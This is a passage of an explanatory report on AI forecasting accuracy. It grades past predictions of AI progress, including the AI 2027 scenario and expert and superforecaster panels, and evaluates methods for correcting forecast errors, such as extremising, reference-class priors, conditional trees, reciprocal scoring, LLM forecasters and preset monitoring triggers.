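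Other forecasters had also been cautious. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered and the terms required AI to work independently. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Mayland was more optimistic than most panellists and gave it a 40% chance by 2030, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

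### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 makes many numerical predictions that people can check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

Several individual results were far from the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, compared with the two months the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

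The grade also depends on the graders' choices, and they were marking their own scenario. Averaging the individual predictions instead of categories of predictions would have given 75% in February. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

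The scenario runs for about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of its pace, its events would finish in mid-2029, and at 75%, in late 2028. But progress may speed up or slow down relative to the scenario. In September 2026 Anthropic had about $65 billion in annual revenue, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the leading company. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

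Lifland told AXRP that the scenario roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Both authors moved their dates later during 2025, and by February 2026 Kokotajlo expected coding to be fully automated in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s. They then moved their dates earlier, and by November 2026 they thought that even a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

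FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks repeated forecasts by well-known researchers and by the Metaculus community. During 2025, only Todd shifted to an earlier date, while several others shifted to later ones. Everyone who updated their forecast between January and April 2026 shifted to an earlier date.

These reversals could be a sign of overreaction. For a forecaster who uses evidence well, the squared changes in a probability *p* should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), a measure of uncertainty. Suppose someone's probability for an event goes from 50% to 20% and back to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but the uncertainty hasn't fallen. A forecaster who uses evidence well could still do this through bad luck. A dozen doing it together would be stronger evidence of overreaction if they had been reacting to different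 evidence, but they were all reacting to the same models and charts.

### Four explanations for the errors

Forecasts for most AI benchmarks since 2022 have been too slow, but those for hydrogen, carbon capture, laundry folding and SWE-bench Verified were not, and neither were the early dates predicted for human-level AI. General caution therefore doesn't explain all the errors. Superforecasters did expect less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, and their caution helped or hurt their accuracy depending on how fast the field moved.

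Missed interactions between trends could explain some of the recent surprises. For example, participants in the 2022 tournament finished just before the release of ChatGPT, whose success brought in money for chips and researchers. AI speeding up AI research is a poor explanation for the tournament's results, because AI was still doing very little of Anthropic's research without close supervision as late as March 2026. Forecasts that include interactions can also be wrong. The AI Futures Model included the effect of AI on AI research in detail but missed the acceleration of 2026.

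A change of pace explains the panel's errors better. Forecasts that extended METR's older trend, or assumed a pace between the old and new trends as Todd's did, were bound to be too low once the faster trend continued. But the pace changed in 2024, about two years before the panel made its time-horizon forecasts. By then, forecasters were giving too little weight to a jump that had already happened, rather than failing to foresee one. Giving it so little weight was defensible in early 2025 but much less so by spring 2026.

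The strongest evidence that forecasters made human-centred assumptions comes from mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 17 years to wire a new house and 27 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. That order makes sense for humans, since many people can learn to wire a house and hardly anyone can solve such a problem, but AI did the mathematics first. The 2016 forecasts show some of the same pattern, with coding arriving earlier than expected and laundry folding later.

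Even Mayland, who named Moravec's paradox as a bias to guard against, began with how rarely people had solved the Millennium Prize problems (one of seven, after an average of about a century). That record of human attempts is weak evidence of what a machine could do if it can keep trying for days and check each step of its proof. Still, researchers may have put these problems last for another reason, such as believing that language models could only recombine what they had read. A human-centred assumption also doesn't explain why people underestimated revenue.

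No single explanation covers all the cases. The record fits a combination of two: forecasters adjusted too slowly to the faster trend in AI generally, and they misjudged mathematics because people find it hard. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to study the reasons forecasters wrote down at the time and check whether those who relied on a particular assumption made larger errors.

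### How much the record can show

The tournament's AI results favour the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would be 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities. But all four depended on better language models. If one burst of progress caused them all, they amount to little more than one observation, and the ratio would be closer to three.

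The same applies to the panel's questions and to AI 2027. One good model can push a benchmark score, a time horizon and a company's revenue all above forecast. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure how well calibrated its forecasters are.

The record is also skewed because only some forecasts can be checked so far. Until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date for it can only be proved too early, so every such date that has been proved wrong was premature. Forecasts of individual milestones are skewed toward caution instead. A 2023 forecast that a milestone would take 27 years is proved too slow if the milestone has already been reached, but it can't be proved too fast until after 2050. Anyone who collects surprising successes in 2026 will therefore find mostly forecasts that were too cautious. Questions about whether a milestone will be reached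 by a fixed date avoid this problem because failures count as well.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so we would learn almost nothing from it about which group to trust.

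## Proposed corrections and the evidence for them

Most of the corrections researchers propose for AI forecasts have passed tests only on other subjects, usually questions about elections, conflicts or prices that could be answered within about a year. Researchers have tested a few on AI, but none on the date of human-level AI.

### Combining many forecasts

Taking the average or median of many forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person. It can't cancel an error that everyone makes. If the shared part of the error has standard deviation *s* and the individual part has standard deviation *d*, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

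s² + d²/n

Suppose people forecast the record time horizon at the end of a year, and the error they all share and each person's independent error are both typically one doubling. One forecaster's total error is then typically 1.41 doublings. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces this to 1.005, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below one.

Extremising, or pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, corrects pooled forecasts that are too timid. Suppose four people start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their probability to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so someone who had all four pieces would reach odds of 2.33⁴ = 29.6, or 97%. The average is still 70%. To correct for this, the analyst raises the pooled odds to a power *a*:

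new odds = (p / (1 − p))^a

With *a* set to 2, 70% becomes 84%.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) found that pooled forecasts matched outcomes more closely after being moved closer to 0 or 100 percent. Their evidence came from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, the project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions.

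The right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If all four people had read the same chart, 70% would be right and 84% too high. People who forecast AI share much of their evidence. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance. Squaring the odds would have lowered that to 0.9%, making a bad forecast much worse.

Adding forecasters can also reduce accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 below. Giving more weight to people with good records works for short-term questions, but Sarma and colleagues consider this an open problem for forecasts decades ahead.

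### Training and anonymous feedback

The Good Judgment Project also tested whether people can learn to forecast better. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a lesson on probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from a base rate and averaging several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that training improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with an untrained group, and that it helped in all four years.

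The effect is reliable but small. A forecaster who always gave 55% to the outcome that occurred would have a Brier score of about 0.20, and improving that score by 6–11% is equivalent to raising the 55% to 57% or 58%. The questions were also mostly geopolitical. AI forecasters still have to choose a base rate, and they can't learn from the training whether a century of human attempts at a mathematical problem provides a good one for machines.

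The Delphi method, developed at RAND, is meant to keep groups from deferring to their most senior or most talkative members. Over several rounds, a facilitator collects everyone's forecasts and reasons separately, sends round an anonymous summary, and asks people to revise their answers. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. In many of these studies, students answered almanac questions, so the results provide little evidence about experts forecasting a new technology.

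In the best-documented Delphi exercise on AI forecasting, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the method to rank research questions, not to predict a date. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered four open questions and 12 then scored the resulting list for importance and feasibility. Checking past forecasts was among the highest priorities, but the exercise couldn't show whether Delphi makes AI forecasts more accurate.

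Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but people may still move towards the majority when the majority is wrong. Participants in the 2022 tournament, which was not a Delphi study, exchanged arguments for months and still greatly underestimated AI.

### Starting from a reference class

A forecaster with a persuasive story about how AI will develop can easily forget how long ambitious projects usually take. Davidson (2021) tries to correct this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* by ignoring nearly everything about AI except that people have been trying and failing to build AGI since 1956. Davidson uses AGI to mean programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

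Each year of research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster first decides how likely success was in the very first year, and writes this as 1/N. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

where *v* sets how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. If *v* is large, failures hardly change it. Davidson generally sets *v* to 1, and then the chance of success within the next *m* years is

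m / (N + n + m − 1)

His central estimate of the chance of AGI in the first year is 1/300. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364, or 0.27%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

Laplace's much older rule of succession is the special case where N is 2. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it implies a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should have believed in 1956.

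Davidson chose N by looking at four reference classes. The table applies his formula to figures from three of them.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build: lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| The same class: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
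| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |

The main objection is that the choice of reference class determines the estimate. The estimates in the table differ by up to a factor of 24, even though they use the same formula and the same 64 failures, and the highest and lowest both come from a single class. Davidson accepts that the choice is highly subjective. The starting year matters too. With a first-year chance of 1/50, counting from 2000 gives 19%, while counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives 0.23%.

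He also tried defining trials by growth in research staff or computation instead of by years. Because both were growing quickly, this raised the estimates two- to fourfold. Combining the versions gave a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

The method has not passed a test of accuracy. Davidson checked that it didn't imply an absurd number of transformative technologies per decade, but a proper test would apply it to many past projects, including failed ones, and compare its probabilities with what happened. The method also leaves out all evidence of how close AI is. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, AI went from failing at school mathematics to solving a Millennium Prize problem. If each year counts as a trial, those six years only add six failures to the formula, which lowers the chance of success in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson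 intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to update, and the evidence it leaves out now matters far more than the result itself.

### Finding early events that matter

People can't wait until 2060 to learn which long-term forecasts were good, so they look for earlier events to judge them by. The questions that attract the most attention on forecasting platforms may have little bearing on the long-term outcome. Conditional trees are a way to find better questions. To build one, researchers ask experts which events would change their long-term forecast, turn the answers into precise questions, and arrange the best in branches according to what has already happened.

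A useful event has to be reasonably likely as well as revealing. One simple measure of its value is the average squared change it would cause in the long-term forecast, divided by the most that any event could cause, which is p(1 − p) when the current forecast is p. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance. An event that has an even chance of happening and would move the forecast to 60% or 40% has a value of 4%. An event that has only a 2% chance of happening but would move the forecast to 95% has a value of 1.7%.

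McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested the approach on a different long-term question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025).

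Even the best question had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, so most of the disagreement would remain whatever the answer. The best popular question had 0.28%. This comparison is a little unfair to platform questions, which people usually write because the events matter in themselves.

The trial measured how much people said they would change their minds. They may react differently when the event happens, and a large change may not bring them closer to the truth. McCaslin and colleagues plan to compare people's actual reactions with their predicted ones as questions resolve in 2030. The process was also very labour-intensive, and the choice of questions depends on the judges. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had made AI safe.

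### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about questions whose answers nobody can check for decades. Researchers divide the forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how closely their answer matches the other group's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate forecasts. If each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for both to choose.

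Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to an ordinary rule that rewards accuracy. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group.

This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try. It doesn't show that they would be accurate about AI in 2050, because forecasters who all make the same mistake can predict one another perfectly. The rule also penalises unusual knowledge. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who had good reason to believe 60%, but correctly expected the others' median to be 20%, would have scored best by answering 20%.

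### Changing what people forecast

Replacing "human level" with concrete tasks makes forecasts easier to check. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the overall pace "just right". But concrete targets don't guarantee accuracy. A Millennium Prize problem is a very concrete target, and researchers were still wrong about it by decades.

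The main advantage of forecasting specific tasks is that forecasters can learn from the results. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low. But a list of tasks may leave out whatever turns out to be hardest, so forecasters still have to judge how the list relates to human-level AI.

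Asking the same question in several wordings, as the surveys of AI researchers do for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), makes the result less dependent on an arbitrary choice of words. But the combined date is a compromise, and the true date may fall outside the range of the separate answers. A simple test would be to ask about short-term milestones in several wordings and see which gave the most accurate forecasts, or whether the combined forecast was more accurate than any of them.

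Recent results give some support for forecasting capability and deployment separately. Todd forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 23% at the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% a year earlier. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. Forecasts of no large effect on GDP or employment were right. A single "AI progress" forecast for all of these would have been badly wrong about at least one. The two kinds of forecast still have to be consistent, because companies can't deploy a system that doesn't exist, and revenue from deployment pays for the next one.

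### A fixed shift to earlier dates

The recent record, much of it from Todd, doesn't show how much earlier to move all forecasts by a set amount, even if forecasters' dates are usually too late.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years too late |
| 97% on FrontierMath (Todd) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than three years too late |
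| Three-hour time horizon at 80% success (most panellists) | End of 2026 | By early May 2026 | Nearly eight months too late |
| $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | Over $100 billion by July | At least five months too late |
| Advances that AI company leaders expected within six months | Six months | Roughly six to 18 months | Up to a year too early |

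Moving the 2047 date for HLMI 28 years earlier gives 2019, which is before the forecast was made, while moving it eight months earlier gives 2046 and makes little difference. Shortening the wait proportionally is no better. Researchers overestimated the wait for the mathematical result about 17-fold, and dividing the 24-year wait for HLMI by 17 would have put it in early 2025.

Shifting a forecaster's dates to offset past errors can correct the same error twice if the forecaster has already fixed it. Todd had expected a pace halfway between the old and new trends, and had assumed that benchmark scores rose by equal steps, when early progress from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate. Moving his dates earlier after that because of his past record would have adjusted for mistakes he no longer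 made.

A fixed shift to earlier dates for HLMI or AGI is therefore not justified. Giving more weight to the recent measured pace is reasonable for short-term benchmark forecasts, because it corrects a known cause of error and fails visibly if the pace changes. A general shift might still prove useful, but someone would have to estimate it from questions that resolved in one year and test it on every question due the next, including those about events that didn't happen.

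### Language models as forecasters

Language models could make several of these corrections much cheaper, if they forecast well enough. The main comparison with people is ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI points out that models can't have seen the answers in training, because the questions are about events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and others are generated automatically from databases of prices, conflicts and other statistics.

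The latest comparison is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither did the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

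The Forecasting Research Institute had expected this slightly later. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and projected overall parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

The superforecasters in the comparison last answered questions in 2024, and the latest models answered different ones, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty and extrapolate. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, only require looking up statistics, while Good Judgment's clients bring it problems with little data. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the examples support the argument.

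Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having people and programs answer the same questions. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 points in summer 2026, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Wilson notes that the four best individual forecasters were still human.

Good forecasting results on general questions don't seem to carry over fully to AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Some experts doubt that there is a systematic problem.

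Models may also be weaker at the conditional questions that conditional trees need. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to measure what the change caused. They can't do this with the real world, but skill at predicting a game may not transfer to predicting AI research.

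### Frequent monitoring and preset triggers

Forecasters gave too little weight to the faster progress since 2024 long after the data had shown it. Sarma and colleagues propose correcting this by tracking many indicators continuously and deciding in advance which results would force a revision. They argue that annual reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Their indicators include time horizons, scores on private benchmarks, the share of AI research that AI does, and effects on productivity. They say people should revise scenarios with late dates if, for example, AI independently completes software projects that last several weeks, or AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

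The research trigger shows why the frequency of reviews matters. The share of research and development at Anthropic that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It would pass 50% in January 2027 if it kept rising by five percentage points a month, or by October 2026 if the odds kept multiplying at the same rate. A yearly review could miss the whole change. But people could argue for months about whether the trigger had gone off, because "substantially automated" could mean several things and one company's figure doesn't cover the whole field.

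The software trigger would be of little use without a reliable way to measure when it has been reached. It is set at two working weeks, or about 80 hours, but METR's tests were unreliable above 16 hours until at least May 2026.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With five indicators, monthly checks and a 2% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 70% if the errors are independent. Requiring the same indicator to exceed its limit in two successive months cuts this to about 2%, but delays real alarms by a month. This requirement helps less if the error persists from month to month, as when developers have tuned their models to a benchmark.

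To make a trigger useful, a forecaster should also write down how large the revision will be. For example, a forecaster might give a fast scenario a 30% probability, and think a trigger has an 80% chance of occurring within a year in that scenario and 20% otherwise. If the trigger occurs, the probability of the fast scenario should rise to 63%. If the year passes without it, the probability should fall to 10%. Committing to both revisions guards against ignoring strong evidence and against only ever moving dates earlier.

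RAND has not tested the proposal, though researchers could try it on past data by choosing triggers using only information available in 2023. Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a policy response. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, including professional examinations, without any dramatic policy change, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues would instead base security measures on demonstrated capabilities and help for workers on observed labour-market effects, with the programmes prepared in advance.
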